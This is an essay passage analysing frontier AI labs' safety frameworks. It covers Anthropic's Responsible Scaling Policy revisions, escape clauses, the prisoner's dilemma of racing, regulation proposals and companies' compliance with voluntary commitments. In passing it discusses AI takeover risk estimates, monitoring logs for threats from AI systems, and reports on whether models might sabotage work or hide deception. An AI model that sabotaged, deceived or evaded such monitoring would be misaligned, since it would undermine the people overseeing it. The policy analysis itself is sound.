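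Karnofsky thinks the RSP's more ambitious targets did harm. They implied that future models would need protection from state-backed hackers, which he didn't think Anthropic could provide in time without pausing, potentially for years. If the company found that a model had crossed the danger threshold, it would have to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

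This is why he values honest disclosure more than a pledge to pause. He doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier lab slow down much on its own, so he thinks the labs may as well admit it. The 2026 RSP instead requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. He compares setting such goals to running a five-kilometer race, where he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

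Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and the wording to improve their behavior. He now expects some companies to do good things because their employees are committed, and other companies to match whatever good practices are visible. Nothing in the new policy forces a lab to write a good risk report. Karnofsky relies on outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass the labs that write bad ones.

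His testimony about pressure is some of the best evidence the abolitionists have. They suspected that a lab would be tempted to skew its tests if an honest result meant stopping, and the person who led the RSP's revision says he felt that temptation around him. He may be right that a lab without a pause commitment can report risks more honestly. But dropping the commitment removes only one reason to play down a danger, because a frank report could still alarm customers, investors and regulators.

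### The escape clause and the mast

Karnofsky has a good answer to critics who accused him of changing his story after the fact. METR's 2023 introduction to RSPs, which he worked on, suggested an escape clause that would let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. His own report on if-then commitments proposed similar language. One critic quoted a passage from that report about delaying AI development "if needed", with no exception for competitors, but the exception appears later in the report. Karnofsky had also written in 2023 that he wanted consensus on conditional pausing because it would make regulation easier to get, which suggests he wasn't counting on voluntary pauses.

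This is a better defense of Karnofsky than of Anthropic. Another critic in the same discussion accepted his account of his own views, but said Anthropic employees had never described the RSP as conditional on what other companies did. At most, they had said the company would revise it as it learned more. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself in advance. He thinks there is probably some truth in the claim that people relied on a promise, but is surprised at how few details he has seen about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Those details may be hard to get, since most of the conversations were private.

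A lab that used METR's escape clause was also supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy without giving that warning, and Karnofsky says he doesn't think the catastrophic risk from today's systems is high.

Karnofsky argues that an alarm would have failed anyway, because there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that stopped in those circumstances might well seem to be raising a false alarm. If such uncertainty is normal, the original escape clause could never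 have worked as METR described it, and Karnofsky now says that its wording set unrealistic expectations for both the tests and the politicians.

### Access to models and users

Reformers also have an argument that doesn't depend on labs copying one another. Some dangers may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, as Karnofsky points out, so researchers can't study them fully in weaker models. The labs have the strongest models first, and they control the training. Anyone who wants to find a dangerous tendency in a new model and change its training before release needs the lab's cooperation.

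Safety techniques also protect people only once they are built into products. In the jailbreak work, Anthropic had to run its filters cheaply on live systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure partners selling its models used the same protections. A university researcher could have invented the filters but could not have done this deployment work.

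This is the part of the reformist case that abolitionists will find hardest to dismiss while the labs keep building. It explains why a lab needs safety researchers, but it doesn't show that people worried about catastrophe had to found a lab or help advance frontier AI. A lab could also give outsiders enough access to do some of the same research. Nobody would need to study the dangers of a stronger model if nobody built it, so the argument also assumes continued development, which abolitionists dispute.

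Access is useful only if researchers have time to act on what they find. CA23 argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. Based on current performance, CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month.

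## The case that reform holds only with law or outside pressure behind it

A lab with a lead of less than a month can't slow down much on its own, however careful its staff are. Some people accept this and still think engagement is worthwhile. They agree with abolitionists that labs drop voluntary promises once keeping them becomes a burden, but they blame the lack of rules that bind every lab at once. They see safety frameworks as drafts of future law and outside testing as practice for enforcing it. A government would also need staff who understand the labs.

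Many people in the industry now accept this diagnosis. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a June OpenAI report saying that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.

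### Why each lab races

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses a definition of a collective action problem from the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest not to.

Two labs with made-up payoffs can illustrate this. Each payoff is how good the outcome is for that lab, counting its profits, its influence and the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt it too.

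| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to hold back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 8 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by holding back and 3 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

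Both labs would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a lab that promised to hold back would lose 2 or 3 points by keeping its word. According to Felstead, the 2023 open letter failed for this reason, and no lab paused for six months because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### How penalties and matching promises help

Suppose the government imposes a fine of 4 points on any lab that races. Racing now gives a lab 4 points if its rival holds back and −1 if its rival races. Holding back gives it 6 and 0 in the same two cases, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. If both labs hold back, neither pays the fine.

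The fine has to be large enough to deter labs even though some will escape it. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a 4-point fine takes an average of 2 points from a racing lab, which isn't enough. The fine would have to be more than 6 points for holding back to be the better choice in both cases. A smaller fine would work if inspectors had better access. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that with harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how labs use their computing power, but it also recommends auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

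Outside pressure can also penalize racing if a lab that races loses customers or staff, or gets sued. Mowshowitz considers legal liability a vital tool but doesn't think it is enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. A lab normally pays damages only after it has harmed someone, and no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe.

A promise to match the other lab can work without a fine. Lab A promises to hold back if Lab B does and to race if B races. B can then no longer get 8 by racing alone. It gets 6 if it holds back and 3 if it races, so it holds back. This works only if A can check what B is doing and B believes that A won't race anyway to get the 8.

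In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said it expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is weaker than a promise to do so. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that Anthropic didn't really want a pause and was making a rhetorical play ahead of its stock market listing.

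Labs could also build trust by taking turns. In the example, a lab that breaks an agreement gains 2 points once, but if its rival never cooperates again, it loses 3 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each round has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments that every lab trusted could let labs de-escalate gradually in this way, though one defection could restart the race. Cooperation would be especially fragile if a lab thought its next model might win the race, because it would then have little reason to care about later rounds.

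Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits the current race at all. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might value mutual restraint at only 2 points if it would be stuck in second place, and so prefer a race, which gives it 3. A rival's promise to match its restraint wouldn't change that preference, but a fine of more than 6 points still would, which is a good reason to prefer law to an agreement among labs.

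American competition law may also prevent labs from making matching promises. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way. Commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.

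Under a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a safety test would pause work on it, and other labs would pause work on similar models. The antitrust risk would be low if each lab decided for itself whether to pause, higher if each signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, and high if the labs signed a contract with each other. Even a lab that expected to win in court might not want to spend years fighting claims for triple damages. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) extends the same concern to milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

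A law requiring labs to stop at specified levels of capability would largely solve this problem, because labs that stopped to comply with it wouldn't be conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

### Hubinger's path from RSPs to regulation

Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023) explains in detail how lab policies could become law. He is Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, previously worked at MIRI and OpenAI, and discloses in the piece that he helped draft Anthropic's RSP.

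In his account, labs would first promise to stop scaling up their models at certain capability levels until they met safety targets. Governments would then base "hard regulation" on this system. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand models' inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception, and governments would make labs demonstrate that understanding before building anything that might be able to take over. Labs that couldn't would have to stop and work on the problem.

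The plan left room for later tests because Hubinger thought researchers could reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but not yet whether it would choose to. He wanted RSPs to state this limitation and leave an explicit gap for the missing safety tests.

Hubinger had several reasons for starting with the labs. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and 20% were proceeding without them, because the solution in such cases was obvious. He also expected early successes to give safety advocates more influence, and labs to accept limits on future models more readily than on current ones, because people give up future value more easily than present value.

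That last advantage is also a weakness. If labs sign up because the sacrifices are far off, they will have good reason to back out when the time comes to make them, as abolitionists predict. The plan therefore needed governments to act before then.

Hubinger told people campaigning for a pause to specify what would end it and to get that condition written into responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He thought even a permanent stop would most likely come about this way, through thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

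At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", but that RSPs enforced by regulation, perhaps internationally, might be. The reviewer thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would adopt good policies soon enough, and doubted that durable American regulation would follow even if they did. Hubinger replied that his post had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible. The post does stress it, though the title gives a different impression.

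In 2026 Hubinger advised putting less weight on this theory because he thought regulation had become extremely unlikely. His advice follows from what he wrote in 2023, but it's a serious concession. If RSPs needed regulation to work as pauses, the people who spent years on them achieved much less than they had hoped.

Hubinger's forecast may already be out of date. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He called for a system like American aviation regulation, with mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, but according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the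 White House was considering making it binding.

But Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge months before this political opening. A law that copied only Anthropic's current unilateral commitments would not require a pause.

### How much time the AI Futures Project wants

Lifland called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction. The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. It also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. It expects this to bring contested judgment calls and many huge problems, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

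Lifland doesn't think these measures would slow AI nearly enough. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before labs could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The group's modeling suggests that even if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The group thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small.

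In its August proposals, the group explained why American law alone couldn't provide those years. It put China's raw lag in capability at four to eight months. But much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms, so the group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The United States could therefore slow down for at most a year or so without falling behind. An international agreement could allow a slowdown of years, and potentially decades.

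To illustrate this with rough numbers, the group imagined a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if labs went at full speed, and around 40% if the United States enforced limits on risk while staying ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about the assumptions behind these numbers, but a 40% chance of catastrophe would be a terrible result for a successful regulatory system.

If the payoff table described the United States and China instead of two labs, no higher authority could reliably fine the one that raced. The two countries would have to rely mainly on matching promises and ways of checking them. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the labs would probably be enough to enforce American rules, but that a treaty would need stronger checks built into computing hardware, because governments can cheat in ways that companies can't.

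The group still thinks American rules would be worth having without a treaty, because China might follow the example and officials would learn how to run a slowdown.

### Who writes the rules

Abolitionists object that the labs will shape any rules they must follow. The White House's recent dealings with the industry give this objection some support. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and a voluntary framework followed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. Basu (2026) summarized the next month's accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Sam Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' petition.

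Companies can influence enforcement too. In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal system was a legal limit on the risk each lab could impose, as estimated by independent assessors. But it warned that labs would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this. Limits on computing power control risk more crudely, but officials can check them more easily and would find it harder to hide favoritism. By December, the group preferred such limits to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

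The danger of industry influence is therefore an argument for simple rules, and a halt is one of the simplest. The AI Futures Project put a temporary pause first among its options partly for this reason. But a mandatory halt would also need legal authority, and the labs would lobby over it too. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that a new federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months to write, and a single judge could then suspend it. That would be as much a problem for abolitionists as for anyone who wants more limited regulation.

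### What labs did without a law

Reformers think this view undervalues what labs have done voluntarily. In the payoff example, a lab never holds back alone, yet Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The example allows only full restraint or none, but real labs can take smaller steps.

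Voluntary steps can also make laws easier to pass, as Karnofsky hoped. He has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can feasibly adopt a safety practice without unduly slowing the industry. Embedded evaluators may become an example. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and by his account the White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. In November he proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

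Amodei also defends the decision to begin with transparency. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so stricter laws might have created pointless work for companies and missed the most important risks.

These are reasonable arguments for trying out safety practices before requiring them. But labs can try only practices that let them keep up with rivals who haven't adopted them, so laws based on their experience will tend to contain the cheaper measures. No lab can show in advance, for example, that a pause of several years is commercially feasible.

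## Whether the labs' own safety frameworks bound them

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to pause that could have made the company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, and the fourth revision removed that promise. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, as its current policy.

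### A pause as the default

Anthropic based the first version on if-then promises. If a model became capable enough at something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). In a post explaining the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

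Anthropic's testing schedule included a safety margin. The company was supposed to retest its models at least every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency). It was also supposed to design the tests so that a model that passed was still a sixfold increase away from the danger threshold, which left room for a fourfold increase before the next test.

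Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The promise didn't require proof that the model would do harm. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that these conditions would force a pause at some point, and Habryka set up a prediction market on it. By April 2026, after Anthropic rewrote the policy, the market probability was about 0%.

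### How the escape clause grew

The first version of Anthropic's framework had a very narrow exception for competitors, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it would imminently cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it, where AI would help to do so. An ordinary competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have come close to qualifying.

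Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it much easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Anthropic might now do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

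When Anthropic added a broad escape clause to its policy matters for the dispute over whether it broke its word. Karnofsky can point to METR's 2023 proposal, which had such a clause from the start, but Anthropic's own policy did not have one until a year later. Anyone who read Anthropic's 2023 policy closely had good reason to think that competition alone would not excuse the company. They might also have missed the change, because the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't list it among the most notable changes in version 2.0.

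### Revisions before the safeguards came due

Most of the changes Anthropic did list in October 2024 look like the result of experience. It extended the longest gap between tests from three months to six because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it with confidence. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, because it decided the level it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. But it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

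Anthropic also admitted four lapses under the first version. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. These failures were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But several of the rules it relaxed had set specific numbers, which made them the easiest kind for outsiders to check.

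Version 2.1, from March 2025, is harder to explain as learning. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. This was the IOU that Habryka complained about, and Hubinger had cited it in 2023 to show that the policy would limit scaling after ASL-3. Anthropic withdrew the promise in an update it described as minor, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. That may be true, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later, so it dropped the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

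Anthropic revised its framework again in May 2025. Of the threats from insiders, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic sensibly argued that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. But the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier than in the month Anthropic activated the standard.

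### The safeguards that did come into force

Anthropic's activation of added protections is the best evidence that a framework can change what a lab does. As Karnofsky explained, the company acted without waiting for proof that the biological risk was high, which is how an if-then promise is supposed to work.

The protections were substantial. In the design Anthropic had published the previous October, filters check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and can intervene immediately. Cheaper models scan conversations afterward and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. A rapid-response team retrains the filters when someone finds a new jailbreak, and customers with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions after vetting. For security, access to model weights requires approval from more than one person.

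Anthropic has kept these protections since. They took engineering time, and the filters sometimes affected harmless customers, so the strongest version of the absorption prediction, that labs adopt only reforms with no downside for them, is wrong. But Anthropic supports the abolitionist argument when it writes that it could implement ASL-3 unilaterally "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and that this might not be true of higher levels.

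### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to convince anyone else that a model was dangerous, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For the last reason, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

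The main changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) were these:

| | Before February 2026 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Anthropic stops training or release if required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic promises delays only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| **Security against theft by states** | Anthropic must have it for sufficiently dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
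| **Existing ASL-3 protections** | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| **AI that automates AI research** | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk enough | Only the higher threshold |
| **Better safeguards at a rival** | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar, but no promise to delay |
| **Risk reports** | Reports on particular models | A report every three to six months on overall risk, covering some unreleased models |
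| **Safety roadmap** | None | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy on pausing used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds that version 2 of the policy allowed an exception only when a rival had reached the danger threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross it.

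The two remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

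Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several labs are a few months apart and at least one is careless. In the payoff example's terms, Anthropic has promised to hold back when doing so would put it at little disadvantage, and to match rivals who hold back, but it has promised nothing if even one rival races.

The new policy also had smaller gaps. It no longer covered radiological or nuclear weapons, and it left out cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy. Yet in the following months Anthropic held back its Mythos models because of the risk of cyberattacks, apparently willing to make a large sacrifice over a danger its framework had just stopped mentioning.

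Anthropic also removed the lower research threshold at a convenient time. On February 10, it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. It removed the threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work, which did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. The company seems to have kept the most demanding part of the reform while dropping the formal threshold.

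Later versions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic let the trust that can appoint a majority of its board demand outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some information had become too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

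The roadmap has produced some results. By April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, though launching a project is not a demanding target. A harder goal was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its public bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of succeeding.

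### GovAI's case for and against

Williams and Freund wrote their analysis for the research group GovAI, though they speak only for themselves. They disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it.

They considered three things Anthropic could have done about a promise it was unlikely to keep. It could have paused when the promise required it and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, as it did. They think this was the best option.

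The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could falsely reassure the public. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt suggests that this was a real problem. But the problem comes from letting a company judge its own models, and having an independent judge would also solve it while keeping the pause.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown that a leading lab considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt the same would follow from a risk report that admits the danger and then justifies going ahead. They worry about this less than some critics do, partly because they already doubted Anthropic would pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise to pause conditional.

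They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, for example by setting a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or by requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have been a heavy burden. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it has to bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances. They also feared that companies with frameworks modeled on Anthropic's would copy the retreat but not the reports.

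### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic has since provided an unusually direct test of these arguments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is close to the higher of the two in its old policy. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the higher threshold would have needed security against theft by states, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it didn't have that security. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than nine months before the disclosure.

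Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

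Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Since July, it has excluded cases in which AI tools speed up research enormously but only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Critics had predicted that labs would adjust the tests when a threshold got close. Despite these adjustments, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later.

The decision was close. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day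 before, the company had said it did not think its newest model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

This episode supports the view that Anthropic reports more honestly now that crossing a threshold has milder consequences, since a company that had to stop at 2 could easily have argued that the figure was 1.97. It also supports the abolitionists, for the same reason. But there is no way to know what Anthropic would have reported in November under the old policy, and a company about to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to disclose a crossing.

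Crossing the threshold still obliges Anthropic to complete its ambitious security projects and log all its critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems. It must also assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings, subject to outside review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported just before the listing that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The required measures are meaningful, but the company can carry out all of them while it continues to train models.

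Later that month, Anthropic did pause the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delay a training run. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary moves toward the legislation he wants and did not claim that the RSP required them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought the danger down to medium or lower and, like Anthropic, committed to pause development if safeguards did not keep the danger below critical.

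In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. It dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, added AI self-improvement, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause resembles one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, but OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released a system.

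OpenAI's framework has also triggered safeguards. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on stronger protections, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it chose caution when its tests were unclear.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was more tentative from the start. If a model set off an early warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take another step, such as running more precise tests. Its February 2025 update presented the security measures as recommendations and warned that one company's precautions would do much less good unless the rest of the field adopted them. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later.

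Meta's framework, also from February 2025, was worded more firmly but defined critical risk narrowly. Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. A model no more dangerous than one already available from a rival might not qualify, so Meta had little need for a separate escape clause.

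Williams and Freund report that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks by March 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks came to depend more on what competitors did, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's gave the companies a good deal of discretion from early on.

### First drafts and unpaid debts

None of Anthropic's major expensive requirements became stricter as its models became more dangerous. Some should have if the company had only been learning from a first draft. Instead, Anthropic broadened the exception for rivals, stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance, and then gave up its commitment to pause and its promise of security against states. Most of what it added was disclosure and review, which are useful but don't stop a company from training its next model.

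Learning is a better explanation for the changes to test schedules and safety margins, and for some of the reworded thresholds. For example, Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological weapons looser in one respect and stricter in another. It now asks whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, not just whether the model gives significant help. But it also now counts weapons as destructive as COVID-19, instead of only those far worse. A company that just wanted fewer obligations would have had no reason to include the less destructive weapons.

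Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Rejecting it was more honest than keeping a pause commitment that could never apply, but the absorption prediction covers reforms that labs drop openly as well as those they keep in name only. The prediction has held up well for the reforms that would have caused the longest delays.

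Version 3.4 leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it likes, and the company writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it already had that freedom before it wrote any policy.

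## How well companies have kept their voluntary promises

Joint promises to governments should be a better test of whether labs keep their word than the labs' own safety frameworks, because a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes but can't so easily rewrite a promise it made alongside its competitors. Companies made the best-known joint promises at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026, and no government attached a penalty to any of them.

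### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and couldn't do.

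Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the commitments. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all, and gave a source for each. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports.

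The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Apple did worst with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also varied a great deal from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Watermarking and provenance** | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
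| **Public reporting** | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| **Research on societal risks** | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| **Information sharing** | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| **Red-teaming** | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| **Society's greatest challenges** | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| **Rewards for reporting flaws** | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| **Model weight security** | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

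The score for watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated images and sound, is high partly because half the companies got credit even though they didn't make models that produce images or sound. The other eight still averaged 83.9%, higher than for any other commitment.

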